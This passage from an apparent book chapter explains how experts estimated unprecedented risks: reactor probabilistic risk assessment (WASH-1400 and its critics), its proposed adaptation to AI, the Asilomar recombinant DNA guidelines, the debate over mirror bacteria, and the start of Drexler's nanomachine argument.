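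The first serious attempt to calculate the risk of a major reactor accident was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed a team of about 60 people, who took three years and spent about $4 million. They couldn't calculate the risk from the operating record, because American reactors of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), without melting any fuel. Even if meltdowns happened at an average rate of one per 200 reactor-years, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

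### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team used a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident into more common failures and combines their probabilities. In a reactor, the accident to worry about is a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. To prevent this, cooling water has to keep flowing even after the reactor is shut down, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat.

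An event tree starts with an initial failure and traces what could follow. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the reactor has two emergency cooling systems, A and B, either of which can keep the fuel cool. The tree branches according to whether A works, and each branch divides again according to whether B works. This gives four paths, and only the one where both systems fail ends in a core melt.

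The analyst estimates the probability that system A fails by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. System A might fail because its pump breaks (4 times in 1,000), its valve sticks (3 in 1,000), a worker has left it switched off after maintenance (2 in 1,000) or its electrical panel has no power (1 in 1,000). Any one of these would make the system fail, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 1 in 100. If the system had a spare pump, both pumps would have to break, and the analyst would multiply their probabilities instead.

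If system B also fails 1 time in 100, and the two systems fail independently, both will fail in 1 pipe break out of 10,000. Pipe breaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, so the core should melt once in 10 million reactor-years.

Now suppose that both systems get their power from the same panel. Each still fails 1 time in 100, but a failure of the panel disables both at once in 10 out of 10,000 pipe breaks. Both also fail for separate reasons in about 0.8 breaks out of 10,000. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 pipe breaks.

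| Path | Separate panels | Shared panel |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems work | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Only A fails | 99 | 89 |
| Only B fails | 99 | 89 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 1 | 11 |

The shared panel makes a core melt about 11 times as likely, although it causes only a tenth of each system's failures. Engineers who tested the systems one at a time would miss the problem, because each system's failure rate is the same as before. When both systems fail from one cause, it is called a common-cause failure. Two safety arguments can fail together in a similar way if they share a false assumption. Fires, floods and earthquakes can also cause such failures, as can a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both systems.

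### The estimate and its critics

Rasmussen's team applied the method to two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and examined thousands of possible accident paths. They estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most core melts to kill nobody, because the building around the reactor would contain most of the radioactivity or the wind would carry it away from towns.

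The team then compared reactors with other hazards. For the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980, they calculated a one in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. Events such as fires, explosions and air crashes were about 10,000 times as likely to kill large numbers of people. These comparisons covered only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, because the team had no comparable data for the other hazards. The team thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction.

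The study caused so much controversy that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group of seven, including critics and defenders, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and an important advance. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

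Lewis and colleagues' clearest example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about 1 time in 10,000, so if failures were independent, the probability would be one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 had a cause that disabled all three rods, it would be one in a million. The team didn't know which model was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would be about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They thought the team should have given a range and carried it through the calculation.

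They also criticised the team's treatment of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker accidentally started the fire, which damaged cables serving several safety systems, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping such cables apart. The last four pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air. Rasmussen's team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues said the same reasoning would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

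Some of the study's mistakes made reactors look more dangerous than they were. It made little allowance for operators improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry did when they saved the reactor. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and couldn't have understated it by more than a factor of 4. But even this company, which had worked on the original study, thought the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

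In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the only part most people had read, and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. In its account of the review, the commission repeated the criticism that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good objections, but it did not give up the study's method.

### What happened next

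About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named such interruptions, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this finding. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, as Rasmussen's team had expected in a typical core melt.

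The accident at Three Mile Island was still a surprise if the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right. American plants had run for no more than about 500 reactor-years by then, so the chance of a core melt in that time was at most about 2.5%. If the true rate was 1 in 4,000, the top of the team's range, the chance was about 12%. The accident was therefore evidence for the higher rate, under which it was about five times as likely.

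In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled safety systems. In 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Fukushima was a common-cause failure on a very large scale, because the water disabled nearly all the generators at once.

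The world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would predict one core melt. The actual number depends on what counts as a core melt.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that melted fuel at large modern power stations | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
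| The same, plus partial melts at older or experimental plants | about 10 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The last row includes accidents such as the one at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966. Rasmussen's team could still report that no fuel had melted in 200 reactor-years because it counted only water-cooled plants, and Fermi 1 used liquid sodium coolant.

The three meltdowns at Fukushima had the same cause, so it makes more sense to count three accidents than five. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least three accidents is about 8%, whereas the chance of at least five independent meltdowns would be about 0.4%, which would make the estimate look badly wrong. The record therefore suggests that the true rate was higher than the team's central estimate, though it may still have been within their range. The record is harder to reconcile with Science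 Applications' view that the study was much too pessimistic, at least if this applied to core melts.

These counts are only a rough test, because Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants. Chernobyl had a different design, which used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and could surge in power in a way that American plants could not. The United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one would be about one in five, so the American record fits the estimate fairly well. But American plants could also differ a great deal from one another, and Lewis and colleagues noted that many lacked an automatic switch that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely at Peach Bottom.

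Plants have also changed after each accident, so an average over 60 years may be too high for a reactor running today. The record provides almost no evidence about the comparison with meteorites. The team put the probability of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in 100 million per reactor per year. As with the LHC's survival, 20,000 reactor-years without such an accident would be unsurprising even if the true probability were a thousand times higher.

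### Weak points and missing branches

The trees were much more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk reliably. At Surry, the largest single contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. Engineers had designed and licensed the plant without noticing how much depended on them. By 1978, owners had dealt with the problem at the affected reactors. They didn't need to know whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000 to see that this was worth doing.

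Breaking an accident into parts also gives people feedback long before the accident happens, which the physicists did not have for strangelets. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, it will happen about once in a million trials. In 10,000 trials, there is a 1% chance of the accident, but each failure will occur about 100 times, so engineers can check their estimates of its probability.

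However, a tree includes only the accident paths that someone thought of. Rasmussen's team admitted they couldn't prove their list was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed anything that would change the result much. They left out sabotage because they could find no convincing way to estimate its probability. Lewis and colleagues found that nobody had yet discovered a missing path that would double the risk. But one of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about all the known and unknown paths in such a complex machine.

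Fukushima shows that listing a danger isn't enough either, because the estimate of it can still be wrong. Lewis and colleagues had included tsunamis in their list of events that could disable several systems at once, and the plant's owner had built defences against them, but only for a wave less than half as high as the one that came.

The argument-failure formula from the physics cases accounts for this kind of error. The team's factor of 5 was meant to cover uncertainty about their failure rates but didn't cover the chance that their model of the plant was wrong. Even so, the method remained in use after the controversy over its first results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gives it a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

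### Applying the method to AI

Rasmussen's team had detailed designs for both plants and failure data for most of the parts, some of it from other industries. The team had no data on some failures, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core, and Lewis and colleagues thought that relying on expert judgement in such cases could lead to serious errors. For a wholly new technology, both the design and the failure data may be missing.

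Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to use the method anyway in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They acknowledge that assessors can't divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators and transformers. Developers train these systems and don't fully understand how they make decisions. An AI system might also fail in a way its designers had not anticipated, and its behaviour can change when developers retrain it. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

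They start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, rather than from its parts. The assessor traces how each of these might lead to harm, and works backwards from possible harms to their causes. Where there are no failure data, the assessor uses reference examples to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

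This makes it easier for critics to see where they disagree, but it depends on people being able to choose the right band for an event that has never happened. The bands also widen quickly when an assessor combines them. If a harm requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the combined probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Even that range holds only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful if the same AI system is involved in all of them.

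For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended drawing the trees to find out how an accident could develop and stating the limits of what was known, without feeling pressure to quantify the rest. An AI company could use such trees to find its own equivalent of the check valves, but not to show that its system was as safe as a reactor.

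## Two biological hazards judged before the organisms existed

Unlike the radioactive material released when a reactor melts down, a harmful microbe can multiply after it escapes, so one mistake might cause a disaster that nobody could reverse. Biologists have twice had to judge a danger of this kind before anyone had made the organism. In the 1970s, they worried about bacteria carrying genes from other species. Since 2024, a group of biologists has warned against building bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

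### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They usually cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome, insert a foreign gene, and put the plasmid back. The bacterium then copies the gene whenever it divides. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the inserted DNA is usually one gene or less, in a bacterium that already has thousands.

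In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The laboratory also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's students, described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Pollack feared the experiment might cause cancer in people.

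For the experiment to cause cancer in people, the altered bacterium would have to get into someone's gut and survive there, the viral DNA would have to get out of the bacterium and into human cells, and it would then have to cause cancer as it did in hamsters. Scientists had some evidence about the last step, because several million people had received early polio vaccines contaminated with SV40. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the information available by 1973 showed no change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew what would happen if bacteria went on copying the virus's DNA in the gut for years. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed that part of the experiment.

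By 1973, the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut the same way. After Boyer described this work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

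Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the committee's answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, as a letter in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One would use plasmids to give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins not already found in such bacteria. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They warned that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so the new DNA might spread widely. They didn't estimate how likely this was and acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

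### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They knew little more about the hazards than they had in July. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions that one working group proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Fredrickson describes the scientists' problem as circular, because the experiments that might be dangerous were the ones that would eventually show whether they were.

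The organisers of the Asilomar conference matched the precautions for each kind of recombinant DNA experiment to a provisional guess about its risk, instead of deciding whether recombinant DNA was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
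|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary rules for a hospital laboratory |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened host bacteria |
| High | Altered organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested host bacteria |

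They thought some experiments should not yet be done, even at the highest level of containment. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The examples came from reasoning about what the DNA might contain. DNA from mammals seemed riskier than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to include hidden viruses that could infect people. Nobody had measured this, so Berg and his co-organisers called the assignments interim and expected to make the precautions for each experiment stricter or looser as they learned more. They wanted the precautions to be strictest at the beginning.

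The meeting's most useful idea was to weaken the bacteria as well as seal the laboratory. The biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on designing bacteria and plasmids that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. As with a reactor's two emergency cooling systems, both barriers would have to fail before altered bacteria could spread. Scientists could also measure part of what they had been guessing, by putting the weakened bacteria in soil or sewage and counting the survivors.

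On the last morning, the participants approved a draft of the statement with only four or five votes against, including Watson's. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, met the next day and adopted it as interim rules. The NIH guidelines of 1976 defined four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), and prohibited some experiments. Most laboratories used *E. coli* K-12, a strain kept by scientists since the 1920s. For the higher biological levels, they had to use versions that needed nutrients rarely found in nature or that died in sunlight and bile, and they had to show how few survived.

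### Giving the virus to mice

The Asilomar statement listed unknowns, including whether laboratory strains could survive outside the laboratory, whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them, and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. These questions were much narrower than whether recombinant DNA might cause an epidemic, and scientists could study each of them without risking an epidemic.

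In an early experiment, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues put the DNA of a plant virus into a plasmid and copied it in bacteria (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977). The plasmid did not infect the plants they tested.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH ran the most important test, a version of the experiment Berg had given up. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40, because it infects mice very readily and can cause tumours in rodents, so if bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal, this test should have shown it. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the complete polyoma genome into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*, and fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. They then looked for signs of infection in the mice.

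To interpret the result, they had to know how infectious polyoma DNA was without its protein coat. In their companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), they found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the virus. The typical infective dose by injection was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. When they fed mice micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times that dose, none became infected. The gut was therefore a strong barrier, even before they considered whether bacteria would release the DNA.

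Bacteria carrying a single copy of the polyoma genome did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. The DNA still worked after being copied in bacteria, since it became infectious again when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid with an enzyme. But mouse cells could not make that cut, so the virus couldn't form the closed loop it needs to reproduce. In this form, the virus was far less dangerous inside a bacterium than on its own.

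The result depended on how Rowe, Martin and colleagues built the DNA. When they joined two copies of the polyoma genome end to end and carried them in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, injections of the phage could infect mice, though much less readily than polyoma virus itself could. A cell can rearrange the two joined copies and free a complete loop of DNA. So the scenario that worried Pollack wasn't impossible, but it required an unusual construct and injection.

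A negative result can't rule out a low infection rate. If a researcher tests 100 mice and none becomes infected, an infection rate of 3% or more is unlikely, because it would have infected at least one mouse about 95% of the time. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually go unnoticed. The NIH group could partly make up for this by giving large doses of a very infectious virus. They still had to assume that SV40 would behave in people as polyoma did in mice, but this was a much smaller assumption than biologists had needed in 1974.

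### Relaxing the rules

The polyoma results appeared in March 1979, after the NIH had begun to relax its rules. The most important step towards relaxing them had been a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A disease-causing bacterium needs many abilities that work together, and K-12 had lost even the ability to colonise a normal gut. By then, several of the people who had signed the 1974 letter thought they had exaggerated the danger.

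In December 1978, the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. Talbot reports that the NIH then revised the rules about every three months, usually to relax them, and partly justified the changes with its own experiments on risk. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that by then many people thought the early estimates of risk had been too high.

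Some of the reassuring evidence was available at Asilomar, where Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British bacteriologists, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group's report included similar calculations. But Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to think them through. The participants found it easier to imagine new dangers than to work out how unlikely each one was.

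Most of them also lacked the relevant expertise. When Anderson asked the members of one working group which of them had handled germs that could cause epidemics, they admitted that probably all of them had too little experience. They were experts in joining DNA, but the danger depended mainly on how bacteria live in the gut and spread between people. The Falmouth workshop came closer to consulting the right specialists.

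### Criticisms of Asilomar

Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that scientists should not make such decisions without the public. The participants never formally discussed the letter. They had an obvious interest in the answer, since they wanted to resume their experiments, and the NIH's first advisory committee consisted of 14 scientists. However, the participants had stopped their own work voluntarily, so self-interest can't fully explain their judgement.

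In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Their recommendation is some evidence that the scientists' interests had not made the guidelines too lax, although the residents had to rely on what experts told them. The NIH later added members with other backgrounds to its committee.

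A more serious gap was deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar statement does not mention. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect against accidents, but not against someone who wants to release a dangerous organism and can make it from a healthy strain. The mouse experiments didn't address misuse either, since they tested whether an ordinary laboratory bacterium would be dangerous by accident.

No disaster followed, but this doesn't prove that the scientists judged well or that they worried too much. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines in 1976, thinks anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the absence of harm and the later benefits. If there had been a 1% chance of an epidemic in 1974, a pause would have been sensible, even though there would most likely have been no epidemic. The pause also held up little research, because it lasted about seven months and covered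 only some experiments.

The record does, however, help show how dangerous the research was. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones (bacteria or other cells carrying copies of joined DNA), and nobody had demonstrated any hazard. Unlike the Earth's survival after one collider started up, this is strong evidence that ordinary recombinant bacteria do not often cause disease. But it covers only the experiments that the rules allowed, done with the precautions they required, so it provides little information about experiments that nobody did.

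### Life in the mirror

Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each of their main building blocks. Their DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" units, and their proteins contain "left-handed" amino acids. A molecule that fits one form often doesn't fit the other.

A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. It can't evolve from existing life, since evolution would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once, but someone might eventually build one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody should build one. The 38 scientists can't rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Their article in *Science* summarises a 300-page technical report,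 which McCarty and Moorhouse explain for general readers in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

#### Could anyone build one?

Chemists can already make some large, working mirror-image proteins, and mirror-image DNA or RNA more than 1,000 units long. A bacterium's genome is usually millions of units long, and nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. The argument is that once somebody learns to do this, the same procedure will work with mirror-image parts. Adamala and colleagues think another route might be to convert an ordinary bacterium in stages.

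This inference is strong because the laws of chemistry are, for all practical purposes, the same for both forms. If an ordinary enzyme folds and works, its mirror image will fold and work on mirror-image materials. The time needed is much less certain. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, researchers expect it to take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, as saying that the time depends on how many steps turn out to be hard.

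#### Could it find food?

Much of what bacteria eat, including sugars and amino acids, has a handedness, and a mirror bacterium would have the wrong enzymes for most of it. But experiments show that *E. coli* and many other bacteria grow well on nutrients without handedness. By symmetry, their mirror versions would grow on these just as well. Adamala and colleagues add that such nutrients are common enough in nature and inside animals to support ordinary bacteria, and that engineers could enable mirror bacteria to use ordinary glucose.

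We can tell from symmetry whether a mirror bacterium could grow in a flask, but not whether it could grow fast enough in a pond to compete with ordinary bacteria that can eat nearly everything there. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage in that competition.

#### Would immune systems stop it?

An immune system detects bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Before it can make antibodies, some of its cells usually have to cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other cells. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and often fail to trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer from this, and from what they know of other defences, that the immune systems of many vertebrates would respond poorly to a whole mirror bacterium. They say plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though scientists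 have studied them less.

A bacterium is much more than a single protein, and some defences, such as stomach acid and the bleach-like chemicals that some immune cells release, don't depend on handedness. Chemists have also known since 1990 that mirror-image versions of certain antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that make holes in bacteria, kill ordinary bacteria about as well as the natural versions. By symmetry, the natural peptides should be able to kill mirror bacteria too. The claim in *Science*, that mirror bacteria would evade many defences that depend on handedness, is consistent with this. It is unknown whether the remaining defences would be enough.

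The next inference is that weakened defences would lead to fatal infections. Ordinary bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. People born without a working immune system can die of bacteria that are harmless to everyone else. If mirror bacteria could enter the body and survive there, they might not need the special abilities that let ordinary germs infect a particular species. They might therefore infect a very wide range of hosts, and the reassurance from Falmouth, that a harmless bacterium lacks what it needs to cause disease, may not apply to them.

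#### Would anything eat it, and would it spread?

Phages kill large numbers of bacteria in nature. To reproduce, a phage has to make the bacterium read its genes, and a mirror bacterium couldn't read ordinary DNA. So the claim that phages couldn't infect mirror bacteria is among the safest in the argument. It is less certain that mirror bacteria would resist the larger microbes that swallow bacteria whole, or the antibiotics that competing microbes produce, and Adamala and colleagues write only that this is possible.

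They compare a mirror bacterium to an invasive species with few natural predators. It would die less often but also find less food, and nobody can calculate from the chemistry which effect would be larger. Most species that people carry to a new place fail to establish themselves, but a few take over. A mirror bacterium differs from all of them, so their record may be a poor guide to how it would spread. The prediction of worldwide spread therefore has less experimental support than any other part of the argument.

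### How the premises combine

The worst outcome needs all of these premises to be true. Suppose that, if someone does build a healthy mirror bacterium, there is an 80% chance that it finds enough food, an 80% chance that it escapes most immune defences, an 80% chance that infections are often fatal, and a 30% chance that it spreads around the world. The chance of all four would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 15%,

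if each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true. With a 3% chance of spreading, the answer would be about 1.5%. These numbers are only an illustration. Adamala and colleagues don't give a probability, and one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate.

Predicting lesser harms requires fewer premises, and a mirror bacterium that infected only some species, or survived in only a few ecosystems, could still do lasting damage. The premises also aren't independent, because the same reversal of molecules would produce most of the bacterium's advantages. If mirror bacteria turned out to be very hard for immune cells to digest, they would probably be hard for predatory microbes to digest too.

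Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first, and some had hoped for years to make mirror bacteria. Katarzyna Adamala gave up her work on a project to build a mirror cell. Scientists with a professional interest in a technology are less likely to accept a false argument against it, so their change of mind is better evidence for the argument than the agreement of people who already feared the technology. The group also included immunologists and ecologists, who were scarce at Asilomar.

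But 38 signatures do not show what share of experts would agree, because unconvinced experts would not have signed. The paper invites others to look for mistakes, and a serious attempt by independent immunologists would be more informative than additional endorsements.

### Objections and the policy response

Some scientists object that it is too early to restrict research for the sake of an organism that may be decades away. The authors agree that it isn't close, and Stanford University (2024) described building entire mirror organisms as not imminent. The main reply is that stopping now would sacrifice little. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, no industry depends on one, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Giving up recombinant DNA, by contrast, would have meant giving up bacteria that make insulin. Kay said that after someone had made a mirror cell, it would be very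 hard to "put that genie back in the bottle".

Another worry is that a ban could hinder useful work on mirror molecules. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that these molecules might make longer-lasting medicines because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. Adamala and colleagues don't propose new restrictions on this research. They want funders to refuse to support attempts to make mirror bacteria, and governments to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA.

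Researchers disagree about where to set the limit between making a single mirror molecule and making a full set of them. The hardest case is the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee took up the proposal in 2025, recommending a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Such a recommendation can rest on a modest probability, since the harm would be very large and waiting would cost little. (The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI, where waiting may cost much more.)

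### Testing without making the organism

Scientists might propose testing mirror life as the NIH tested recombinant DNA, by making a weakened mirror bacterium in a sealed laboratory and giving it to mice. They could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, much as the safest strains of *E. coli* depended on nutrients that are scarce there. Adamala and colleagues reply that laboratory accidents happen even at the highest level of containment, and that bacteria can evolve to survive without the nutrient.

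They also object that, even without an accident, once a weakened mirror bacterium existed it would be comparatively easy to engineer a version without the safeguards, and other people could repeat the method. The most dangerous thing in the laboratory during the polyoma experiment was a mouse virus that was already common, whereas in the mirror experiment it would be a new organism and the knowledge of how to make it. Deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar statement left out, is therefore a large part of why testing a whole organism in small steps is so much riskier with mirror bacteria.

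A similar problem arose in the 1980s, when companies wanted to release engineered microbes into fields. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (1987) points out that nobody could completely assess the risks of a release until after it had happened. Regulators could at least begin with greenhouse tests, but even a greenhouse test of mirror life would require someone to create the organism first.

The remaining option is to test the premises separately. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror-image versions of the molecules on a bacterium's surface to see whether the cells respond, and check whether enzymes in blood or in predatory microbes break such molecules down. Adamala and colleagues support research on how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, as long as it doesn't involve making mirror bacteria or their key precursors. They also want scientists to develop ways to detect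 mirror bacteria, in case someone makes them anyway.

Symmetry allows further tests with ordinary bacteria. A mirror bacterium living on ordinary food is the mirror image of an ordinary bacterium living on mirror-image food, so both should grow at the same rate. A researcher could therefore find out how well a mirror bacterium would grow in blood or pond water by growing an ordinary one in the same mixture with the handedness of each nutrient reversed, or more simply by leaving out the nutrients that have a handedness. Similarly, testing a mirror-image copy of an immune protein on ordinary bacteria would show what the natural protein could do to mirror bacteria. The result with antimicrobial peptides came from a test of this kind.

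These tests could lower the estimated risk more than they could raise it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of immune evasion at 60% and the chance of worldwide spread, if immune systems fail, at 40%. The chance of both is then 24%. If experiments showed that immune cells recognise mirror molecules well, the chance of evasion might fall to 5% and the chance of both to 2%. If they showed that immune cells hardly respond at all, the chance of evasion might rise to 95%, but the chance of both would rise only to 38%, because the experiments would provide little evidence about spread.

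That last premise is the hardest to test piece by piece. Whether a mirror bacterium would establish itself in soil depends on how it would evolve and on thousands of species that would compete with it, eat it or carry it elsewhere. Experiments with reversed nutrients could show that it would starve in most places, which would be very reassuring. If they showed that it would grow, scientists would have to rely on models of ecosystems, and the only direct way to check those models would be to release the bacterium.

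## The dispute over self-replicating nanomachines

Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so nobody doubts that such machines can exist. A mirror bacterium would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but with mirror-image molecules. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler made a bolder argument from living cells, claiming that people could build self-copying machines that worked quite differently from cells and used much tougher materials. Scientists still disagreed about this twenty years later.

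Drexler wrote for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He gave the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

### From ribosomes to assemblers

Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random, but cells have more control. A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler called ribosomes proof that molecular machines "can be programmed to build complex molecules". Some proteins act as motors, struts and bearings.

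Drexler expected engineers to begin by designing new proteins and using them as machine parts. Because protein stops working when it is dry, frozen or hot, they would then use the protein machines to build others from stronger materials. For example, an enzyme-like machine might add carbon atoms to one spot, layer on layer, until they formed a diamond fibre. The goal was the assembler, a device that guides chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build another assembler.

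Cells are strong evidence for the first part of this argument but much weaker evidence for the rest. A ribosome works in water and links about 20 kinds of amino acid. That doesn't show that a dry machine could build diamond, or that engineers could get from ribosomes to such a machine. Drexler relied on calculations for those claims.

### Grey goo

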